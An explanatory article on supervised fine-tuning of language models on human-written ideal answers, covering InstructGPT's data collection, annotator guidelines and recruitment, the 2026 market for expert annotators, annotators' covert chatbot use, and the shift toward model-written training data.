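# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on ideal answers written by people

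## What fine-tuning on ideal answers is

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a general-purpose language model into an assistant. People write good answers to a set of requests, and further training raises the probability that the model gives those answers. Researchers used this kind of imitation to steer vehicles and simulated aircraft three decades before chatbots became common. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, SFT is now standard practice in many language model projects. It usually comes before any other training on human feedback.

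### Continuing a text and answering a request

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 175 billion parameters.

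Pretraining runs the model over a vast amount of text and adjusts its parameters so that, at each position, the token that actually came next becomes more probable. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used a Google model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

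This procedure does not train a model to treat a request as something to fulfil. On the web, the line "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" might be followed by an explanation, but it might just as easily appear in a list of essay topics, where the most likely next line is another topic. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, given this request, might well begin writing similar phrases. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might respond to the same prompt by writing about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the pattern of some random web page.

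*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes real examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. The base model can therefore often answer, but an answer is only one of several probable continuations.

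Newer base models differ a good deal in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured this by having a second model judge each output. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time when they received the bare question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of the models tested. One plausible reason is the pretraining text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to direct training in answering questions.

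### What a demonstration does to the model

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an ideal answer for the model to imitate. Annotators are people the developer pays or recruits to write, correct or rate answers. For the moon-landing prompt, an annotator might write two plain sentences about people flying to the Moon and taking pictures. SFT is further training on many such pairs.

The training program joins the prompt and answer into one text and looks at each token of the answer in turn. Suppose the answer begins "People went". After the prompt, the base model might give "People" a probability of 1% and "Explain", the start of another request, 20% (both figures are invented). The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of "People", then adjusts the parameters to raise it. Because probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of the other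 openings falls. The program does the same for "went", with "People" already in place, and so on to the end of the answer. The loss is a single number that measures how improbable the written answers are under the model, and training reduces it.

Fine-tuning on ideal answers applies the pretraining procedure to different text. The RLHF Book explains that the loss function stays the same, but developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of it so that the model learns to produce answers rather than requests. The last token of each answer marks its end, which teaches the model to stop. The book includes an exercise that fine-tunes a base model of about one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end where they should.

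Nowhere does the program receive a reason why an answer is good, or an example of a bad one. It has the tokens, and it makes all of them more probable: the facts, the tone, the length, any mistakes. What makes this useful is that the same parameters serve every prompt, so a change that favours answering in thousands of cases tends to carry over to requests that no annotator saw. More than 96% of the data that Ouyang and colleagues used was English, yet their finished model could often follow instructions in other languages, though it frequently replied in English. (That model had also gone through reinforcement learning, so SFT cannot take all the credit.)

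Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, or roughly one part in 740. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) infers that training this brief has little room to teach new abilities, and mostly "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone.

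### Imitation before language models

Imitation learning trains a system to copy a skilled person. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which records what the person did in each situation and trains the system to do the same. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as closely related to behaviour cloning, since both learn from an expert's demonstrations without an explicit measure of success.

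Accounts of learning by imitation usually start with Dean Pomerleau's self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. In his first paper on the system, *ALVINN*, he trained a small neural network on 1,200 artificial road images, each labeled with the correct steering direction. By 1991, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he had the network imitate a human driver instead. Each input was a camera image, and the desired output was the direction the person was steering at that moment. After training on five minutes of human driving at about four miles per hour, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had never encountered.

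Pomerleau also saw the main weakness. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains no examples of how to get back there. He therefore made 14 shifted copies of every image, as though the van had drifted, and corrected the steering direction for each. Language models have the same problem when an answer goes wrong in a way that no annotator's answer did, and there is no obvious equivalent of shifting the images.

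One reason to copy people rather than write down rules is that people can sometimes demonstrate a skill they cannot fully describe. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, says this is often true of people who operate machinery. It also seems true of explaining things to a six-year-old. Most adults could write a decent explanation of the moon landing, but few could completely specify what such an explanation requires.

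*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reviews flight-simulator work in which three people flew the same route 30 times each. A learning program turned the recordings, about 90,000 events in all, into rules for the controls. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly because the program had pruned away the pilots' stray corrections. But its rules linked situations to actions without representing a goal, and it could fail entirely in a situation outside the recordings. The researchers also built a separate autopilot from each pilot's recordings, since people fly the same route in different ways. Developers of language models generally pool different people's answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained one model on the combined answers of about 40 contractors.

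### From public datasets to InstructGPT

The first large experiments in teaching language models to follow instructions reused datasets that already had answers, such as translations or questions about a passage, instead of asking people to write ideal answers. Wei and colleagues took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a sentence pair became a request like "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by the translation. They called the training "instruction tuning" and the resulting model FLAN. To check that it had learned more than the training tasks, they tested it on types of task left out of training. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. When the researchers removed the instructions from the training data but kept the answers, performance on new tasks fell substantially.

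Sanh and colleagues instead crowdsourced the wording of their prompts. Thirty-six people contributed, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Fine-tuning can still help small models, although FLAN found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. Within months of that result, OpenAI had a fine-tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters whose answers annotators preferred to those of the full-size GPT-3, though the test used customers' requests, not unseen types of task.

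That model belonged to the InstructGPT family, which Ouyang and colleagues trained in three steps:

1. Annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, most of the approach's human writing, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
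3. On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human answers or rankings attached, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model so that answers with high scores became more likely.

The other two steps depend on the first. The SFT model produced most of the outputs that annotators ranked, and both the reward model and the reinforcement learning started from it.

Annotators liked GPT-3's outputs least, followed by those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model, and the model that had gone through all three steps. The three-step model won 73.4% of comparisons against the SFT model. Demonstrations therefore gave a clear improvement, and rankings gave a further one. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which is some evidence that the models had not merely learned their own annotators' tastes.

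The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, with about a million examples from each. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts, and the T0 version won 26.8%. The comparison favored the SFT model because its demonstrations and the test drew on the same kind of customer prompts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what customers asked for, while classification and question answering, the staples of public datasets, made up about 18%. In this test, training on the tasks customers wanted mattered more than the number of examples.

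The three-step order became a template, but not every model follows it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT.

### Three uses for human feedback

A person who wants a better explanation of the moon landing can help in three quite different ways.

She can write the explanation herself, and SFT makes the model more likely to produce it. Her answer is something to copy.

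She can read four of the language model's explanations and rank the one about astronauts taking pictures above the one about orbital mechanics. A reward model learns from many such judgements to score explanations, including ones that nobody has rated. Reinforcement learning can then use those scores as the objective for training the language model.

The developer can instead use that objective when a child's question arrives. The program samples, say, 16 explanations, scores them all and returns the best one. This procedure is called best-of-N. The model's parameters don't change, and the improvement comes from searching, which requires extra computation for every answer. Best-of-N is the simplest version of planning an answer against an objective, an approach the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for at length.

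One system can use all three. Nakano and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. They fine-tuned it on the commands human demonstrators issued, trained a reward model on comparisons between answers, and used the reward model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 sampled answers.

The difference matters because a demonstration provides one good answer without showing whether a different answer would be nearly as good or much worse. A learned objective can score any answer, which makes it useful but also risky, because some of the scores will be wrong.

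### The work and its decisions

A team that fine-tunes on ideal answers first chooses prompts, which determine the kinds of request the model will practise. It then finds writers, who may be contractors, specialists or another language model, and tells them what "ideal" means when two virtues conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the priorities can change even within one project. Because its budget is limited, the team must also choose between more answers and better ones. For training, it decides how far each step moves the parameters and how often the model goes over the same answers. For testing, it decides whose prompts to use and who judges the results. It then decides whether annotators should spend their next hour writing more answers or ranking the ones the model now gives.

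## Collecting ideal answers from annotators

Ouyang and colleagues described in detail how they collected the demonstrations for InstructGPT, including the median length of an answer. Their account is still a good introduction to the work, although developers now also buy answers from lawyers, doctors and screenwriters.

### Choosing the prompts

OpenAI needed examples of what people would ask an assistant before it had an assistant for them to ask. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom sent it direct instructions. The team therefore began by having annotators invent prompts of three kinds:

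- For plain prompts, annotators thought up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied enough.
- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction together with several example queries and responses.
- For user-based prompts, they started from the uses that people had described when applying to join the waiting list for OpenAI's models.

The team trained early versions of InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and offered them in the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. The text customers typed there became the second source of prompts. Customers saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could use their data for training. The team did not use text from customers' finished products.

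One customer may send the same template hundreds of times with a different product name in it, so the team looked for prompts that shared a long opening and removed the duplicates. It took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It also split the data by user, so that no one had prompts in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the test could have partly measured how well the model had learned individual customers' habits.

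Contractors then sorted the prompts by use. The shares below come from the prompts for the reward model, and the lengths are those of a typical request.

| Use | Share of prompts | Median prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 45.6% | 52 |
| General questions | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarizing | 4.2% | 284 |
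| Classification | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 149 |

Annotators had invented 11,295 (89%) of the 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations, and customers had sent the other 1,430. Annotators wrote less than the total suggests, because the team often built several training examples from one few-shot instruction by choosing different sets of its example queries and responses.

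The roughly 13,000 answers written for InstructGPT were also short. The median length was 18 tokens, or about one sentence, for annotators' own prompts and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. Writing them probably cost less than one might expect from their number.

### Writing the guidelines

The InstructGPT team's criteria were that an answer should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Its published instructions, which annotators used to judge outputs in the final evaluation, explain these criteria in fairly practical terms. A helpful answer addresses what the user meant to ask, even if the question was badly phrased. It doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds no details that aren't in the original text. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer points out that she didn't, since replying that the reason is unclear would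 be misleading.

These criteria conflict whenever a user wants something false or dangerous. The team put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a result of the training rule, the models usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. The team considered training the model to refuse some requests, but worried that it would also refuse innocent ones and that the right point at which to refuse would differ from one product to another.

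For the evaluation, the instructions included an exception to the rule that truthfulness and harmlessness come first. Annotators should prefer the more helpful of two outputs if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The instructions leave much to annotators' judgment, including what counts as "slightly", but give them all the same question to answer.

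The team rewrote its instructions during the project, sometimes because they were confusing or inconsistent. That is sensible, but answers written before a change still follow the old rules. A developer can pay someone to revise those answers or accept that the model will learn a mixture of old and new rules.

Guidelines can also have unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished InstructGPT model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that the model hedges partly because they told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the model would have learned the habit through rankings. Annotators who follow the same advice when writing answers would put hedges directly into the text that the model imitates.

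### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates took a test with four parts:

1. They flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. The researchers compared their flags with their own.
2. They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again checked for agreement.
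3. They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final choice was subjective. The team included the fourth part because it wanted people from a range of backgrounds but could not legally hire based on demographics.

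Only one part of this test involved writing, and it covered only sensitive subjects. But the team labeled as sensitive just 0.9% of the training prompts with demonstrations, compared with 6.9% of those for rankings. The test was therefore better suited to choosing people to rank outputs than people to write answers. It also didn't check candidates' knowledge of any particular field.

After hiring the annotators, the researchers trained them for the project and gave them detailed instructions for each task. They answered questions in a shared chat room, where they also dealt with cases that the written rules didn't cover. They kept the team small so that they could keep up this contact.

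### Writing, reviewing and correcting

An annotator first works out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The InstructGPT team told its annotators to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This is better than having them guess, because training would treat the guess as an ideal answer. The annotator then writes the answer, and ideally someone else reads it.

Projects review annotators' work in different ways. *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. It describes one project where people wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists, which other workers then reviewed. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a language model researcher who writes as circe, describes a friend who produces mathematics data for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale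 AI. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve each question and its final answer. The friend mostly corrects a model's work instead of writing a full solution. He replaces the first wrong line, and the model tries again from there. Reaching a sound solution typically takes up to three or four corrections.

An invented example shows what a reviewer might do with a weak answer. Suppose a user writes that a landlord is keeping $300 of a deposit because of scuff marks on a wall, and asks for a short email telling him that this is illegal. The guideline, modeled on OpenAI's evaluation instructions, is to help the user get the thing done, to invent nothing, and to put accuracy first on legal matters. An annotator submits this:

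> Great question! Here is your email. "Dear Mr. Harris, I was a model tenant for three years, so your decision shocked me. Charging for scuff marks is illegal under state law. Return my $300 by Friday or you will hear from my lawyer. Sam"

The reviewer changes it to this:

> "Hello [landlord's name], You kept $300 of my deposit for scuff marks on the wall. I consider these normal wear and tear and don't think I should have to pay for them. Please return the money, or send me photos of the marks and a receipt for the repair. [Your name]"
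>
> I haven't called the deduction illegal, because that depends on where you live and how bad the marks are. A local tenants' group may be able to tell you.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cut "Great question! Here is your email." | The user needs only the email, and a model trained on many such openings will learn to use them. |
| Replaced the two names with blanks | The user gave no names. |
| Cut the three years as a model tenant | The annotator made this up. OpenAI's instructions give a similar case, in which a reply to an email should not invent an excuse. |
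| Replaced "illegal under state law" with "normal wear and tear" | The annotator knows neither the state nor the condition of the wall, and a false legal claim could hurt the user. |
| Cut the deadline and the threat | The user asked for neither, and they could make the dispute worse. |
| Added the request for photos and a receipt | The landlord now has to either pay or justify the charge. |
| Added the note below the email | The user asked for a particular claim and should know why it is missing. |

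If helpfulness had come first, a reviewer might reasonably have kept the word "illegal", since the user explicitly asked for it. The model would then have learned something different from the same prompt and annotator.

A reviewer could also have rejected the answer and asked for a new one. Correction makes sense when most of the text is usable, as it is here. If the annotator had misunderstood the request or copied the answer, starting again would probably be quicker. Whether the reviewer corrects or rejects an answer, they should tell the annotator why, or the next answer will have the same faults.

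### Agreement, and whose values the answers carry

Ouyang and colleagues report that when two of their annotators compared the same pair of outputs, they preferred the same one 72.6% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the quality or similarity of the answers that annotators wrote. There is no equally simple figure for writing, because two excellent emails to a landlord might have hardly a sentence in common.

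Even for comparisons, 72.6% agreement leaves a lot of disagreement, since two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening test doesn't seem to have produced people who agreed with each other more, though it may have had other benefits. To save money, the team usually assigned each comparison to only one contractor, so for most comparisons it couldn't see whether its annotators would have disagreed.

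The answers used to train the model reflected the annotators' own ideas of a good answer. Of the 19 annotators who filled in an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and almost nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. But the annotators were paid to follow the researchers' instructions, and the researchers settled the difficult cases, so their preferences, and indirectly OpenAI's, also shaped the answers. Customers had an influence through the prompts they sent. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's social circle. The researchers acknowledge all of this and don't claim that these were the right people to ask.

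The team labeled only 0.3% of the training prompts with demonstrations as requests for a moral judgment, and 8.6% as requests for opinions. Most of the values in the answers probably appear in less conspicuous choices, such as how blunt to be, when to add a warning, and whether to use the word "illegal". Annotators make choices like these even when writing a recipe or a cover letter, and may not notice that they are choices.

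### Volunteers and employees

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) describes a dataset of demonstrations collected without hiring annotators. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant. They also rated each other's messages, so the project didn't have to pay for reviewing either. But the volunteers were self-selected, and those who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male.

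More than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers for its model Dolly in March and April 2023, encouraged by a contest. Databricks wanted data that anyone could use commercially, which was a problem with answers generated by OpenAI's models. It told employees not to use generative AI and, apart from Wikipedia for some tasks, not to take information from the web. An employer knows who its contributors are and can easily reach them if something goes wrong. However, the writers all work at a software company and are writing outside their normal jobs.

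OpenAssistant covered many more languages than Dolly, but Dolly was simpler to organize. Neither project could easily have collected a hundred answers from cardiologists, so developers who want such answers generally have to pay for them.

### The market for experts in 2026

A few companies now recruit professionals and sell their work to AI developers. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in 2023, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Dzieza reports that Mercor claims around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

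The pay they advertise is high as well. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor put its average at $105 an hour, with $50 for "generalists", who check AI search output for errors among other things, and up to $350 for someone with expertise in psychiatry. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives top rates of $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. A listing in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150, which the publication had not independently verified. All these rates come from companies or listings, and they don't show how many paid hours a worker can get.

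Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours of helping families, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*. Her team of 40 contractors writes prompts based on fictional cases, such as a request for the developmental history of a pupil who needs special support, with interview notes and a medical report attached. Another team reviews the model's answers.

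Annotators now do several jobs besides writing the ideal answer, or "golden output". Workers told Dzieza that they also write detailed checklists for judging answers, invent requests that a model can't yet fulfil, and describe each step they took to reach an ideal answer, as if writing out a chatbot's reasoning. In more elaborate projects, a group of professionals role-plays a fictional company for several days and produces a hundred or more documents, which other workers use to write harder prompts and new ideal answers. This work can involve a financial forecast for an imaginary mining company, which is far more complex than the 18-token answers of InstructGPT.

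Most of the workers' complaints are about time and unpredictability. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer whom he calls Katya, enjoyed her first project, in which each prompt, ideal answer and checklist took several hours. Managers paused it two days after she started and then canceled it. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less. She also had to find requests that the model failed at, with no extra time to do so. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding as they went on, while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

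Others describe the same pattern. A communications specialist told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client sharply cut the time for each task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over. As the number of workers on the project tripled, her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter says that companies hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

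Neither people who write about a bad job nor people whom a recruiting company puts forward are a random sample. Surveys help a little. For the Communications Workers of America's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median wage was $15 an hour. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey was not limited to people who write expert answers, and one worker in the report rates search results for Google. The $15 median therefore doesn't disprove Mercor's average of $105, but it shows that one company's average reveals little about the people who train AI.

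The InstructGPT contractors were much happier. Of the 19 who answered a satisfaction survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, and all were glad they had done the work. Their employer ran the survey and fewer than half the team replied, so the results are hardly conclusive. Still, the contractors were part of a small group and could ask the researchers questions directly. Workers on the 2026 platforms often don't know who the client is, and several told Dzieza that their managers gave contradictory instructions.

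Some of these disputes have reached the courts. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle a case over unpaid waiting time and the classification of workers as contractors. Surge AI, another supplier, faces wage theft claims that no court has decided yet. Workers have also sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of their computers.

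Poor working conditions matter to the developer too, because they affect what annotators write. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate said it was often too short to do the task accurately. An annotator who has ten minutes left to answer a question about rental deposits, for example, is unlikely to look up the law.

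### What a thousand answers cost

If a developer wants 1,000 answers and each takes one hour of paid work, including writing and review, the work costs $50,000 at Mercor's generalist rate of $50 an hour, or $105,000 at the company's stated average of $105. These sums cover only wages, not the supplier's fee or the developer's own staff.

The total depends heavily on how many answers reviewers reject and how long each answer takes. If reviewers reject one answer in five and the hour spent on it is lost, the developer has to pay for 1,250 hours to get 1,000 usable answers, which raises the two totals to $62,500 and $131,250. If the answers are only one sentence long and take ten minutes each, including review, 1,000 of them cost about $8,300 at the lower rate.

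For the longest tasks, the number of hours affects the cost more than the hourly rate does. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her hourly pay isn't known, but at $105 an hour this cut would reduce the cost of a task from $840 to about $368. Whether the answers are still worth buying depends on what the writer leaves out to meet the shorter target.

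Workers can earn less than the advertised rate. Outlier advertised $50 an hour to circe's friend, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If he spent equal time on both kinds of task, he averaged $37.50 an hour. His actual average was lower because he wasn't paid for two hours of onboarding or for questions that the model answered too easily.

Recorded hours can also be misleading. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, was so afraid of losing his job for being slow that he switched off the software that timed him and finished tasks for free. If many people do this, the developer will underestimate how long the tasks take and may set the next target even lower.

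### Annotators who use chatbots

The retail expert whose target time had more than halved was supposed to write requests that a model couldn't answer. She eventually turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT what they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. Data companies strictly forbid using chatbots this way, but annotators can evidently use them to write prompts as well as answers.

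For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that classifies text as human or synthetic. The experiment involved only a few dozen people and a task well suited to chatbots, so the figure shouldn't be applied directly to specialists who have passed an interview.

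Later measurements were similar. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used language models for a summarizing task when nobody had told them not to. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on a research platform, and about 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The true share could be higher, because people may not want to admit it.

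None of these researchers studied people who write demonstrations for a living. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI, and employees of data companies told Dzieza that keeping it out was a constant battle. These reports show that some paid writers use AI, but not how often.

When annotators secretly use chatbots, the developer doesn't know what it has bought. It may pay an expert $105 for an answer that a chatbot could have produced for almost nothing. Its model may then pick up another model's mistakes and stock phrases from text that everyone believes a doctor wrote. If the developer later compares "human" with "synthetic" answers to decide which work better, some of the "human" answers will be synthetic too. Dzieza mentions "model collapse", the gradual decline that researchers have found when models train on other models' output. That seems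 too strong for a dataset in which some annotators have cheated. Developers often use model-written answers on purpose and can get good results, as the next section explains.

Reviewers have two main ways to check whether an annotator used a chatbot. The first is to look at how the text was entered. A person writing an answer pauses, deletes and revises, whereas a chatbot's answer is often pasted in all at once. This check catches careless annotators, but anyone can evade it by retyping the answer by hand. It can also wrongly flag honest annotators who draft in another program.

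The other way is to look at the text itself. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West trained their classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT and on summaries by ChatGPT. Having both kinds of text for the same task makes detection easier than it is with a general-purpose detector. A developer can do something similar by giving its prompts to popular chatbots and checking whether an annotator's answer is suspiciously close to one of theirs.

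A detector that is usually right can still wrongly flag many answers that people wrote. In a made-up example, chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 chatbot answers and 45 human answers, so a third of its flags are wrong. It is therefore better to treat a flag as a reason to look closer than as grounds for dismissing the annotator. A reviewer can ask the annotator to explain a choice in the answer or to write another answer during a video call. Someone who knows the subject should be able to do either.

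In the larger experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the estimated use by about half. But the summaries from workers who were asked not to use the models contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

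## Human-written or model-written answers

Many developers now get their training answers directly from a model, although data companies forbid annotators to use chatbots. The best-documented fine-tuning datasets of 2026 contain few answers that a person wrote from scratch. People still do some of the writing, but they more often choose problems, edit drafts and check results.

### Four sources of answers

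Suppose a developer needs an ideal answer to a hard geometry problem. An annotator can write the solution or correct a model's draft, as circe's friend does at Outlier. The developer can also use a stronger model's solution. This is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on answers or probabilities from another (the teacher).

The remaining option is rejection sampling. The developer's own model attempts the problem many times, a program keeps the attempts that pass a check, and the developer then trains the model on those. This resembles best-of-N, except that the selected answer goes into the training data instead of to a user. Developers often filter a teacher's answers in the same way.

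A program can check an answer to the geometry problem by comparing its final result with the known one. An email to a landlord has no known answer, so a reward model usually has to pick the best of several drafts, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

Rejection sampling also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, 16 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 81% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to 15%, and at zero, more sampling doesn't help. A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning, which the model then learns.

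| Source | Main cost | Typical errors | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the answer | Paid time, often an hour or more for a hard task | Slips and gaps in knowledge that vary between writers | Tasks that models fail at; matters of taste |
| A person edits a model's draft | Less paid time, if most of the draft is usable | Plausible mistakes that the editor misses | Long solutions with a few wrong steps; changes of style |
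| A stronger model writes it | Computation or access fees | The teacher's mistakes and habits, repeated in many answers | Large datasets for tasks the teacher does well |
| The model's own best samples | Many attempts for each answer kept | Lucky guesses and anything else that passes the check | Math and code with checkable results |

In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies his RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert estimates that having a person compare answers costs $1 to $10 or more per comparison, while having a model such as GPT-4o do it costs less than a cent. The gap is probably at least as large for written answers, because people take longer to write an answer than to compare two. Model output also keeps getting cheaper, while the price of human labor stays roughly flat.

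Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about preference data, that human data is noisier but less biased than model data. Something similar is probably true of answers. If 40 annotators each misremember a different fact, no single mistake appears often enough to have much effect. If a teacher model is wrong about a fact, it may repeat the mistake in every answer that mentions that fact, and SFT on each of those answers makes the trained model more likely to repeat it too.

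### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, only people could write good enough answers. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his book, Lambert says this changed when GPT-4-class models arrived. He considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo too unreliable to have generated training data or supervised its production.

Meta trained Llama 2 partly on its own outputs in July 2023. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the recipe as SFT followed by several rounds of rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. People's ratings still influenced what counted as a good answer, even if a person hadn't written it. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta thanks its annotators for work it calls key to improving the model's performance.

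A year later, Llama 3 went through six rounds of training. In each round, Meta's team trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt and fine-tuned on the ones that scored best. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Each new round started from the best models of the previous one. The reward model served only as a filter, because the team didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that was the last stage of InstructGPT's training.

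Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend his entire budget for alignment data on preferences instead of demonstrations. Lambert reported this in a 2024 post on his newsletter, Interconnects, and concluded that preferences were now the only human data in the standard recipe. That was slightly overstated even then, because Lambert himself reported that Apple used both human-annotated and synthetic data for its models that year and had replaced human demonstrations only in some domains.

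Apple's researchers also found that the best model after SFT was not necessarily the best after reinforcement learning. To get an idea of how much reinforcement learning could improve each candidate, they therefore sampled several answers from it and used reward models to pick the best answer. A developer that plans to continue with reinforcement learning should care less about a model's average answer than about whether it sometimes produces a very good one.

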